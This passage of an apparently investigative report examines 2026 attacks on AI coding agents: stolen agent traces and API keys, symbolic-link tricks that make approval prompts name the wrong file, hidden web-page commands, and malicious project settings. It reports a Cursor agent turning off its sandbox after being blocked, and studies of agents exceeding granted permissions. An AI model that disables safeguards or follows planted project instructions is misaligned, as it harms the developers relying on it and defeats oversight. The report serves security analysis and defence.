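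For two weeks outsiders tried to work out how the extension had got into the marketplace. Phorion reported finding it on Open VSX, an open marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation that supplies Cursor, Windsurf and other editors. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security disputed this and said the tampering happened in Cursor's own marketplace. Cursor's report of 13 November supports Sharma. Until then, Windsurf users had reason to wonder whether they had received the same package. Anthropic told Microsoft, which analysed the code on 30 October, that Anthropic's systems were not compromised.

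The link to Fireworks also became public before Cursor confirmed it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Cognition, a rival maker of coding agents, said on a podcast that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped the attackers get into Cursor, but he called this preliminary. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported on 7 November that neither Cursor nor Fireworks had confirmed it.

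Cursor had reasons to wait before explaining the cause. The intruders were active until 1 November, and a public account of how they got in could have shown them which weaknesses Cursor had not yet fixed. Searching a large set of traces for credentials also takes time. Neither reason applies to a private message to someone whose key was in a stolen file, because that person can cancel the key without knowing how it was stolen. Network Security Magazine reports that Cursor notified affected users, but not when, or whether they included people whose data was in the traces as well as those who had installed the extension.

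### Notices down the supply chain

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, and many of them hold data about their own users. A person whose data was stolen could therefore learn of it only after Fireworks told its customer and the customer worked out whose data was involved.

Fireworks wrote in its 9 October bulletin that the intruders had read environment variables in a limited number of accounts, and that it had found no evidence of access to datasets or personal information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later update in which Fireworks added billing information and, for some accounts, stored secrets, datasets and unfinished models to the list of affected data.

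**Uber.** ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes a legal filing in which Uber dates the theft of its data to 7 October. Fireworks had detected the intrusion the day before, and it told Uber two days after the theft. The thieves used Fireworks's credentials to copy images of driving licences, with names, addresses and dates of birth, from cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks's work. Uber's security team oversaw that storage and had turned on alerts, but none went off, because the credentials were valid and the thieves moved the data through connections that the break-in at Fireworks had opened.

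This may explain how Fireworks could say publicly, on the day it told Uber, that it had no evidence of access to personal information. Fireworks could see that someone had misused its credentials. But the files were in Uber's storage, so the records of who had read them were probably there too, where Uber could see what had been opened.

Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* reports that Uber had confirmed the theft by 13 October. Uber dated its letters to drivers 10 November. The known total then grew with each state's filing. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* listed 7,870 people in three states. ITPro counted at least 16,236, and UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* cites an Oregon filing with a total of 149,346.

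The productivity company Notion used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use the assistant. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of data, which at first looked like synthetic test data. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) describes what followed. Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted everything it had stored there. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed that they had reached chat transcripts. Notion wrote to the affected customers the next day. It said that less than 1% of workspaces were affected.

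If the theft happened in the breach of 24 October, as the dates suggest, Notion's customers heard of it 16 days later. Fireworks contacted Notion nine days after the breach and confirmed six days later that the data was real. Notion told its customers the next day. It might have warned them on 6 November, when Fireworks first raised the possibility, but it could not yet have told them which conversations to look at.

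The maker of the coding agent OpenCode moved faster. According to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), someone attacked its console, where users store keys for AI providers, on 16 October. The company told users the next day to cancel and replace their keys, and contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some users still reported unauthorized charges, ranging from a few hundred dollars to more than $1,000. OpenCode did not disclose how the attackers got in, and no evidence links its breach to the one at Fireworks.

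OpenCode could act quickly because it knew whose keys it held and could give everyone the same advice. Northflank, a hosting company, went further after Wiz alerted it on 30 October, asking customers to assume that the intruders had read every environment variable. Some customers must have replaced keys that the intruders had not read, but that is little work compared with the harm a stolen key can do, and Northflank did not have to wait for the investigation before warning them.

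### How quickly thieves used stolen keys

Northflank and OpenCode were part of a wider run of attacks that Wiz called Black October. Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI software that reported incidents between October and early November. It listed nine on 30 October and later added five more, the last of them Blacksmith on 5 November. Many of the attackers were looking for environment variables, especially keys for AI models. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and not enough evidence to blame a single group.

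Infobae reports that Wiz traced two companies whose keys leaked through one of these platforms. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft. The test was a single request from a home internet address, which checked the keys of several organisations at once.

The heavy use came days later. At first, the first company's key received between 14 and 120 requests a day, which Wiz takes to be checks that it still worked. On the fourth day it received about 800,000 requests to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours, and about 90% succeeded. The second company had restricted what its key could do, and the key appeared in what looked like a resale group seven days after the theft. One address then sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. At list prices, the two companies' bills would have come to more than $100,000. Wiz found that someone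 had used the same version of the same program to examine both keys beforehand, so a single supplier may have tested keys for several buyers.

A warning within a day, like OpenCode's, would have reached both companies before the heavy use began, but one after nine days, like the one Notion received, would have come too late. Two cases cannot establish a normal delay, and some OpenCode users were charged almost at once. Still, the cases suggest that customers can look for one small, successful request from an unfamiliar address. That request would appear as a single line in the kind of itemised usage record De Swardt asked Anthropic for, but it would not noticeably move a usage meter.

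The stolen keys were useful because AI providers accept them from anyone. Fireworks warned customers that deleting a key from a platform does not cancel it. If a developer stores an Anthropic key with a hosting service and deletes it there after a breach, Anthropic still accepts the thief's copy. The developer has to revoke the key with Anthropic, create a new one, and check Anthropic's usage records for the period between the breach and the revocation.

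### Keeping traces without keeping their secrets

Vendors can make stolen traces less dangerous by masking secrets, deleting traces sooner, or storing the parts of a trace separately, but each method means losing some evidence.

Masking secrets before storage would have stopped the attack on Cursor after the bucket, because the attacker used credentials in the traces to open the internal services. Investigators would lose little, since few questions about attribution depend on the characters of a password. But they do need to know which password was used. If an agent deletes a database and the trace shows the command with the key replaced by asterisks, nobody can tell whether the agent used the developer's own key or one it had found in an old configuration file.

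A vendor can keep that information by replacing each secret with a fingerprint, a code calculated from the secret and a separate key stored elsewhere. The same secret always gives the same code, but a thief who has only the traces can't work back to the secret. If a secret later turns up for sale, the vendor can calculate its code and find every session that used it.

Software finds secrets mainly by matching patterns, so it catches keys with a fixed format more reliably than passwords written in ordinary sentences. On 11 November, Notion revoked keys for its own service that it had found in the stolen messages. Because a company can recognise keys it issued, Notion could have run the same search before it sent the conversations to Fireworks. It could not revoke other companies' keys, so it asked users to replace any credentials they had typed into the assistant.

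Most of the stolen traces dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the intruders copied them. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic applies to many of its customers, they would already have been deleted. The usual objection to short retention is that investigations often start late. The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log lasted about a year, and a customer who wanted to check old entries after the fix needed old conversations to do it.

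That objection justifies keeping a copy for investigations, but not the copy in Cursor's bucket, which was there to share data with a supplier. A vendor that trains models on traces can delete the shared copy when the training run ends and keep another under stricter control. Credentials should expire too. Cursor's traces were dangerous mainly because keys from 2025 still worked in October 2026. If those keys had expired after 90 days, the thieves would have had private conversations but no way into Cursor's internal services.

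Promises about retention also need checking. Notion said that Fireworks had agreed by contract not to keep its data, but Infobae notes that Notion's notice does not explain why Fireworks had the transcripts. Fireworks said that its service for running models keeps no data by default and that it had found no effect on that service. Both statements could be true if the transcripts belonged to the classification work for Insights, which may have needed stored files, or if someone had copied them to a development machine. A customer could find files left in its own account by listing them regularly, but it could not find copies on a supplier's development machines this way.

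Cursor had made the key it gave Fireworks read-only. This protected the traces from alteration, the usual worry about audit logs, but not from being copied by a thief. The key also gave access to traces from many people. A key for a single job, valid for a few hours, would have exposed far less. An alert on the amount of data read in a day might also have caught what Uber's alerts missed, since a supplier with valid credentials rarely needs to copy everything at once.

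Vendors can also split the trace into two parts. The time, session, account, tool name and source of each approval take up little space and rarely contain secrets. An investigator could use them to answer many of the questions about a commit like Ana's, including whether anyone approved it. The prompts, file contents and command output contain most of the secrets, so a vendor could encrypt them under another key, keep them for a shorter time, and open a session only when someone investigates it. But an investigator trying to find out who planted an instruction needs the full trace before that shorter period ends, because the answer is usually in a file that the agent read.

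Dividing records only partly protected Notion's users. In the great majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts named neither the author nor the workspace and left out the results of the tools the assistant had used, so a thief could not simply sort them by company. But UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* points out that the text still contained everything people had typed. Text can identify its author, as Reuters showed when it named victims from the Aur0ra group's chats.

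Notion was able to write to the affected customers, so it must itself have kept enough information to connect many of the conversations to their owners. Owners of affected workspaces can review the exposed data and send members a link to download their own transcripts, so each person can see which passwords to change. Cursor's audit log omits prompts and replies, so a customer's administrator would have to rely on Cursor to find out what a developer's stolen traces contained.

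## Approval prompts that named the wrong file (GhostApproval, 2026)

The records described so far can show that a user approved an action, but not what the approval prompt said. If the prompt was inaccurate, the logged approval can be misleading. On 8 July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described this problem in six coding tools. A tampered project could make an agent change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Some of the tools named only a harmless project file when they asked for approval, and others made the change before asking or never asked.

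### How a link hides the real file

A *symbolic link* is a small file that contains only the location of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file instead. Developers use links for ordinary purposes, such as making `current` always lead to the newest version of a program. Git stores links with a project's other files, so anyone who copies the project to a Mac or Linux computer gets the links too. Windows creates them only in Developer Mode or with administrator rights.

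In Wiz's test, the attacker publishes a project containing what looks like a settings file, `project_settings.json`. The file is a link to a list outside the project, which holds the SSH keys that may log in to the developer's computer. (The altered extension in Cursor's marketplace added its key to the same kind of list.) The setup instructions in the project's README include adding a line to the settings, and that line is the attacker's key.

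The developer asks the agent to set up the project. The agent reads the README, proposes the edit, and the tool asks whether it may change `project_settings.json`. When the developer agrees, the operating system follows the link, and the edit adds the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in.

Wiz says this gives the attacker lasting access without a password, but that is true only if the computer accepts remote logins. Many computers don't, which also limited the attack on Cursor's users. Wiz also demonstrated a link to a shell start-up file, which is more dangerous because the file's contents run the next time the developer opens a terminal.

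### What the six tools showed

The tools differed in whether they asked at all, and when.

| Tool | What the user saw | Vendor's answer | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button, after the write | Accepted | Language server 1.69.0, 27 May | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected as outside the threat model | Later versions warn; the start date is disputed | None |
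| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged on 24 February | None by 8 July | None listed |
| Cursor | A proposed change with the link's name | Accepted | Version 3.0, 5 June | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | Accepted | 22 May | Under assessment on 8 July |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged on 23 June | None by 8 July | None listed |

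In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to a sensitive configuration file, but the approval prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" This is probably because the harness builds the prompt from the tool call, which contained the link's name, and not from the model's reasoning. An employer would have trouble discovering the mismatch afterwards, because Claude Enterprise transcripts leave out reasoning.

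Wiz's account of the model's reasoning is inconsistent. One quotation describes the file as a configuration file for zsh, a command shell, and another describes it as Claude's own settings file. Wiz also attributes the zsh sentence, word for word, to Augment. Wiz may have run several tests or misplaced a quotation, but in both versions the model had identified a file that the approval prompt did not mention.

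Windsurf saved the change to disk before its Accept and Reject buttons appeared, so clicking Reject could only undo it, and an attacker's key would have worked in the meantime. Augment wrote through the link without any dialog. It also followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials and repeated the contents in the chat.

Wiz says the three vendors that accepted the report were prompt, although each took about three months to release a fix. One of the three was Google, which owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek notes. Amazon issued a CVE even though most customers received its fix automatically, whereas Microsoft had cited automatic delivery as a reason not to issue one for the gap in Copilot's log.

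### Anthropic's reply

Wiz reported the problem to Anthropic on 14 February, and Anthropic replied the next day. It wrote that users must confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts there, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had then explicitly approved the edit. Anthropic called the scenario "outside our current threat model" and closed the report as informative.

Wiz objects that consent requires accurate information. A user who approves a change to a project file has not decided whether to change the login list, and their approval does not show what they would have answered if asked about it.

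Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. Claude Code asks about individual edits even after the user has trusted the folder, which makes sense only if some of those edits are worth refusing. The user has to judge each edit from what the prompt shows. A developer would have to inspect the project's files to detect the link before answering, whereas the tool can look up where a link leads in one step.

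Anthropic's position is stronger as a general limit on what vendors must protect against. A hostile project can do damage that no prompt could display, for example through a test script that runs thousands of lines of code, so a vendor can reasonably decline to protect users from everything in a folder they chose to trust. That doesn't excuse a prompt that names the wrong file, and Anthropic did change the prompt.

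### When Claude Code began to warn

Wiz reported that current versions, "2.1.173+", find a link's target and warn before writing to sensitive files. On 7 July Anthropic told Wiz that the warning for edits had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. It said an internal review had prompted the change.

Anthropic's (2026) release notes for versions from 2.1.32 to 2.1.42 don't mention links. This is weak evidence against Anthropic, because release notes often leave things out. Wiz's test is stronger evidence, because its table gives the affected version as 2.1.42, released on 13 February, and the prompt it got from Claude Code contains no warning.

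Both accounts could be true if Claude Code already checked for links but did not explain the result on screen. The notes for 2.1.49, released on 19 February, support this explanation. According to them, prompts triggered by path-safety checks now show the reason "instead of a bare prompt with no context". So the check probably existed before Wiz's report, and users began to see an explanation five days after it. The notes don't name links, so this remains an inference. It would also mean that the person who answered Wiz did not know about the check, since "we already warn about this" would have been a better reply.

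Version 2.1.173 is probably just the version Wiz looked at when it prepared its post. *Claude Code 2.1.173*, Tech Dev Notes' summary of that release, describes small changes to the model's instructions and doesn't mention links.

These dates apply to edits made with Claude Code's own file tools. Shell commands that copy a file had a separate gap, which another company reported in May.

### SymJack, the same trick with a file copy

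Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes an attack on six command-line agents, including xAI's Grok Build. Cursor, a separate program, later took the same name.

The agent starts by reading the project's instruction file, which includes a step to copy what look like video files into a documentation folder. The "videos" contain configuration text, and the destinations are links to the agent's own settings files. The developer sees a request to copy a video and approves it. The new settings add an MCP server that runs the attacker's code the next time the developer starts the agent.

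Adversa AI's project has the agent copy files with a shell command because agents' file-editing tools often flag sensitive files, while the check on shell commands covers only the text of the command. The settings files are empty when the developer downloads the project, so inspecting it beforehand reveals nothing suspicious. On servers that test code automatically, agents often run with no one available to approve their actions, in which case the attack needs no approval.

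| Tool | Warning in Adversa AI's test | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None in 2.1.128, partial in 2.1.129 | Out of scope |
| Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI | None | Declined; explicit approval is intended behaviour |
| Cursor CLI | None | Duplicate of an earlier report about links |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Only for links leading out of the project, without the real target | No answer at publication |
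| Grok Build (xAI) | None | No answer at publication |
| Codex CLI | None | Declined as theoretical; the user approves the copy |

Google applied different threat models to two of its own products. It fixed the weakness in Antigravity's editor four days before Adversa AI published on 26 May, but it treated the same weakness in the command-line version as a case of users attacking themselves.

Adversa AI says that Claude Code no longer deceives users because it now shows the real destination, but its own comparison of the two versions is less favourable. For a link to the project's MCP settings, version 2.1.129 warned about a sensitive file but still gave the link's name. For a link to an SSH key, the main question contained no warning. The `.ssh` folder appeared only in the second answer, which allowed access permanently, so a user who clicked the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss it.

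The change does not appear in the notes for that version, copied in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.129*. Later notes show Anthropic closing related gaps one at a time. According to claudekit's *Claude Code 2.1.160* (2026), since 2 June Claude Code has asked before writing to several shell start-up files. On 9 November Anthropic extended its path checks to copy commands that a model writes with their full location, such as `/bin/cp`, which until then did not get the same checks as `cp`.

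### Tying the approval to the file

Wiz and Adversa AI both ask vendors to find the link's target before prompting and to show it in the prompt. Wiz would add a warning whenever the target is outside the project. That warning wouldn't be enough against SymJack, because the settings files it overwrites are usually inside the project. Tools would also need to flag files that control the agent.

Accurate approval prompts can help approvers catch many more attacks, at least when the approvers are automated. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared prompts written by the agent with a card that separate software built from the action itself. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. In one example, a compromised agent tries to send the user's boss a report with a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description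 and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients. Overall, the card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the study doesn't show how many developers would notice the attacks.

Kodathala and colleagues base their model on European payment rules, which tie a customer's confirmation code to the amount and payee on the screen and cancel the code if either changes. An approval for an edit could work the same way, covering one change to one file. They were able to measure whether an action could be changed after approval in eight agent frameworks, and four allowed it.

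In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured how far Claude Code 2.1.197 went beyond its permissions when nobody was attacking it. Each test gave it an ordinary task and a permission granted in advance.

| Permission | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | The test script read a file that the permission didn't name | 20 of 20 |
| Run `cat`, which displays files | A substitute program with the same name changed a file | 20 of 20 |
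| Use a rule saved in an earlier session | It applied in a later session without a new question | 20 of 20 |
| Run one script, granted to the main agent | A subagent ran it | 18 of 19 |
| Run one exact `git commit` command | A hook added an unrelated edit to the commit | 9 of 20 |
| Fetch one website | A shell command tried to reach another address | 0 of 19 |

The high figures depend on Wang's strict definition of what a permission covers. Many users would expect "run the tests" to include whatever the tests read, and saved rules are meant to work in later sessions. Wang also set up the hook and the substitute program, so the rates don't predict how often this happens in ordinary projects. The most telling result is from the commit test, where the model sometimes proposed a narrower commit that would have left out the extra edit, and Claude Code refused it because the command didn't match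 the permission exactly.

Wang then built a token that ties each approval to the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. It stopped the subagent and the reuse in a later session. It did not stop the test script, and it stopped only one of the commits with the extra edit, because in the other cases every recorded field matched what the user had approved and only the effect differed. In GhostApproval, too, the file name in the request never changes, so a token that covers only the name would still be valid.

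In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) binds the approval to the file itself. The agent runs in an enclosure and can reach files only through a *broker*, a separate program that finds the actual file behind each name. If an action needs a person's approval, the broker shows that person the real file. The approval works once, expires after ten minutes, and is valid only if the name still leads to the same file.

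That last check matters because links can change after the user approves an action. In an early version of Commey's system, the agent could get approval to read a harmless certificate through a link, redirect the link to a password file, and use the same approval to read the passwords. The tool therefore has to check the path again when it acts, even if the prompt showed the right one.

### What a sandbox stops

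Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several defences. A list of permitted tools let 66 succeed, and adding a sandbox like those in current products reduced this to 56. The broker held 14 for a person to review and let two through, both of which disguised a secret in traffic to a permitted address.

A replay of GhostApproval got past the ordinary sandbox, which covered the programs the agent started but not the agent's own file-editing tool. SymJack uses a shell command, but a sandbox that lets commands write anywhere in the project would still let that command change settings files there. A sandbox has to protect particular files inside the project as well as everything outside it.

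On 30 October 2026 Anthropic added a setting that makes Claude Code's file-editing tools refuse to write outside the working folders in every permission mode. This addresses the kind of write in GhostApproval, though the release note doesn't describe how the setting treats links. The setting doesn't address SymJack's copies, which use the shell and stay in the project.

Stricter confinement can block ordinary development work. Commey's prototype completed 43 of 46 routine operations but only four of seven full workflows. It could not create a Python virtual environment or run a build that starts other programs, both of which developers do often. It asked for approval eight times in the 46 operations. The tests used one small project on a Mac, with a simulated reviewer who approved everything.

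### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

An accurate prompt helps only users who read it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The sample is small, but reports of damage give similar evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not given enough information, for example by showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Some reports belong to both groups.

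*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common prompt, a raw command on one line, is also the least informative, so users answer many questions that tell them little. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns vendors not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Kodathala and colleagues found that an agent could exploit this by asking repeatedly. Even against their strongest design, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with a simulated human approver.

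One remedy is to limit what "always allow" permits. ConLeash, the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, confines each such answer to a defined boundary, whereas the ordinary screen in the experiment gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Participants could still click to dismiss the prompts, but each approval gave the agent less access. To stop a GhostApproval attack, the boundary would have to apply to the file the link points to rather than to the link's name.

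Another remedy is to have software answer approval prompts. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, describing it as a middle way between approving every file change and skipping permissions altogether. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistake as a person if it receives only the link's name. The language models in the blind-copy example approved the attack because they had only the agent's description. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a benchmark in which automated reviewers missed some actions that went beyond deliberately vague instructions.

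Turning off approval prompts removes even that check. Anthropic has changed Claude Code's skip-permissions mode so that it no longer asks before writing to shell configuration files or files in the `.claude` folder, the kinds of files that GhostApproval and SymJack target.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise by stepping in when needed instead of approving each action. Interrupting can stop an agent that is drifting from its task, but not a single write that takes a fraction of a second.

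### One approval with both paths

Suppose that Ana, the developer whose name was on the 03:12 commit, downloads an unfamiliar project, asks her agent to set it up, and approves one edit. A week later her company finds a stranger's key in her login list. The vendor points out that she approved the edit. A useful log entry would contain the following:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt appeared | 10:14:07 |
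| Path on the screen | `project_settings.json` |
| Real path found before asking | `/Users/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys` |
| Answer | Approved once, by a person, 10:14:09 |
| Path written | `/Users/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys` |
| Write completed | 10:14:10 |
| Also recorded | Session, tool version, fingerprints of the file before and after |

If the log's field for the real path named Ana's login list, that would show that she approved a change to a project file and the tool changed the list instead. The vendor could not argue that the information was unavailable, because the tool had found the real path before it asked her. An empty field would mean the tool had never looked up the real path. If the field named a harmless file, something had redirected the link between the check and the write, and the tool should have noticed.

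The times matter too, because in a tool that behaved as Windsurf did in Wiz's test, the write would come before the answer, so Ana's approval could not have authorised it. In auto mode, the path on the screen would be blank and the source of the answer would be the classifier, so the vendor could not claim that Ana had approved this edit.

The entry could also support the vendor's case. If the screen had shown `/Users/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys` and Ana had answered within two seconds, she probably did not read it, and the vendor could fairly say that its prompt had named the right file.

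The entry would not show who planted the link. The project's Git history might, unless the attacker committed it under a false name.

Current logs contain only part of this. For SymJack, Claude Code's telemetry with tool details turned on would record the copy command and the link's name, but not the link's destination. An investigator would have to check the link in the original project folder, which is impossible if the folder is gone and unreliable if the link has changed. Claude Code also began writing the reasons for auto mode's refusals to the session trace in version 2.1.193, according to *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.193*, but an investigator of these attacks would need the reason for an approval.

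The code that displays the approval prompt should log the path it displays. If a vendor reconstructs that path later from the tool call, the log will show what the prompt should have displayed, which may differ from what that version did display. In the dispute over whether Claude Code warned about the link, Anthropic relies on a release date and Wiz on what it saw on the screen. A log entry from Wiz's test computer with the version number and the full text of the prompt would show whether the warning appeared.

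Commey's broker already keeps much of this information. It stores the agent's original request with the approval, shows the reviewer the real file, and logs that file with the decision, the reason for it, and whether the action ran. It writes the first record before acting, and doesn't act if it can't write it. It signs its records so that others can detect changes. In Ana's case, the entry should also leave her computer immediately, because the attacker can now log in as her.

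## How vendors answered reports of attacks from trusted folders

Anthropic rejected the GhostApproval report partly because the user had already told Claude Code that the folder was trustworthy, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. Coding tools ask once for each project folder whether the user trusts it, and a "yes" relaxes many later checks. This is called *folder trust*, or Workspace Trust in VS Code. Vendors gave the same answer to several other reports in 2026, including one about an attack in which the developer only opened a web page stored in the project.

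### Five built-in browsers

Several coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a project or read a web page. In October 2026, Forever Security, whose software blocks attacks on coding agents, published research on the browsers in five of these tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes the findings.

An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Vendors loosened these rules to make their previews work, and in each of the five products, Forever found one rule that no longer held.

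In Cursor, a web page showed a "Start setup" button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user could approve it by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. Forever's command only opened a calculator, and the attack did not work every time.

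GitHub Copilot let a page report its own address to the app, which accepted any text formatted as a web address. Forever used this to display github.com/login above a fake sign-in form. The agent's list of open tabs showed the same false address, so a user who asked the agent which site they were on would also have got the wrong answer.

Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop let a local HTML file read the rest of the disk. The attack begins when a developer asks the agent to set up a project that looks like a financial report. The agent offers a link to an HTML file in the project, and the developer clicks it. VS Code and Claude Desktop confine such a page to its project folder, but they did not apply the limit to a *web worker*, a background script that the page can start. Codex had no folder limit. The script finds files worth stealing by reading the hidden index files that macOS leaves in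 every folder someone has opened in Finder. On Forever's machine, it collected and sent out files including SSH keys and npm tokens.

| Tool | What Forever's page or file could do | Vendor's answer | State on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a command after one keypress | None to the report of 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | Forever had not yet reported it | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
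| Claude Desktop | Read the disk | Declined the report of 23 July | Not among the tools still open to attack |
| VS Code | Read the disk | Declined | No fix |
| Codex | Read the disk | None to the report of 27 July | No fix |

Cursor released a fix within three weeks but never replied to the researchers. OpenAI had still not responded after 94 days, when the research became public. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, recommends that teams using Codex or VS Code take the list of trusted projects from each machine's configuration file and check every HTML file in those projects for the attack's pattern.

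Earlier, in October 2025, OX Security showed that a link could make Cursor open a malicious page in its built-in browser. Cursor was using an outdated version of Chromium, the browser engine behind Chrome, in which OX Security counted at least 94 known vulnerabilities.

### Two reports about Claude Desktop, one day apart

Anthropic declined Forever's report of 23 July, citing folder trust. It accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. The two reports probably described nearly the same weakness.

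Noma had already reported a Claude Desktop flaw, which it called SneakPeek, on 4 July. The app's preview pane automatically displays HTML files that Claude reads or edits. According to Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek*, the app blocked scripts in files smaller than 256 KB, but it saved larger files to a temporary location and opened them from there without the block. A filter meant to stop pages from reading local files was also inactive. Noma hid its script in a large test coverage report, a type of file that is often big. The attack only required a developer to ask Claude to look at the report.

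Anthropic rated SneakPeek 8.7 out of 10 and released a first fix. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Noma got around it with a web worker, the kind of script Forever also used. Noma first reported SneakPeek on 4 July, so its report of 24 July probably described this second attack. Cybersecurity360 dates the first fix to 24 July, but Blanco (2026), in *SneakPeek*, dates it to 9 July. Anthropic released the final fix on 17 August, 44 days after Noma's first report and 25 days after Forever's report. That fix presumably closed Forever's route too, because Help Net Security lists only Codex and VS Code as still open.

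Folder trust can't easily explain the different answers, because both attacks start when a developer chooses to open an unfamiliar project. Noma's attack is somewhat worse because it needed no click on the file. Noma also had an open case that Anthropic had already rated as serious, so its second report probably reached people working on the problem. Forever's report may have gone to someone who knew nothing about it.

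### What one click permits

The most detailed dispute over folder trust concerns Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026. *TrustFall* shows how a downloaded project can run code on a developer's machine as soon as the developer trusts the folder.

The attacker puts two files in the project. One defines an MCP server and the command that starts it. The other is a Claude Code settings file that approves the server in advance. When the developer presses Enter at the trust question, Claude Code starts the server with the developer's full rights and no sandbox. The command can download more code and run it from memory, so the project need not contain a suspicious script. This happens before the model does anything, so there may be no sign of it in the session trace. Adversa AI therefore advises anyone who has run Claude Code on untrusted projects to replace the credentials that the machine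 could reach, whatever the logs contain.

Claude Code's dialog includes the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a note that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But the server can read files anywhere the developer can. Before version 2.1, the dialog had a warning that a project's MCP configuration could execute code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. Anthropic has since removed both.

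Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI also start a project's servers after one keypress, and all four tools preselect "yes". Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, Cursor CLI warns about them in general, and Copilot CLI doesn't mention them. Vaughan (2026), in *The TrustFall Vulnerability*, argues that Codex CLI is not affected. Codex CLI's absence from Adversa AI's list is weak evidence of that, because the list covers only the four tools Adversa AI tested.

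Anthropic declined the report. It considers the trust dialog the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, and holds that a user who answers "yes" consents to all of that configuration. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues that the dialog doesn't show users what they are agreeing to.

Anthropic treats it as a vulnerability if a project's code runs before the user answers the trust question, and as the product working as designed if it runs afterwards. Its earlier decisions fit this distinction. In October 2025 it fixed a flaw that started a project's servers before the user had answered. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes that flaw and another, in which a project's settings redirected Claude Code's traffic and exposed the developer's API key. Both received CVE numbers. Adversa AI lists a third, from March 2026, in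 which a project's settings skipped the question altogether.

In July, Tego AI (2026) tested the same boundary with a project whose instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, imports a symbolic link to a file elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code includes that file in its first request to the model. It doesn't warn the user that the file is outside the project, because it checks the link's name, not the location of the file it points to. GhostApproval relied on the same mistake. Anthropic had already fixed this mistake twice in its permission checks, assigning a CVE number each time, but it remained in the code that loads instructions at startup. Anthropic closed the report as informative, again because the user had trusted the folder.

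The headline of Tego AI's press release overstates the basic attack by describing the file as sent to attackers. The request goes to Anthropic, and an attacker would receive the file only if the project also redirected Claude Code's traffic. Tego AI describes that redirection as a separate, known behaviour, which conflicts with Adversa AI's table, where Anthropic is listed as having stopped project files from changing the setting that controls it. Anthropic may only have stopped the redirection from taking effect before the user is asked whether to trust the folder.

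### The arguments over folder trust

A coding agent has to run a project's code to be useful, and no prompt can show everything that code might do. The vendor therefore has to ask the user at some point whether to take the risk, and a natural time to ask is when the user opens the folder. A warning for every risky setting would also add to the prompts that users already dismiss without reading.

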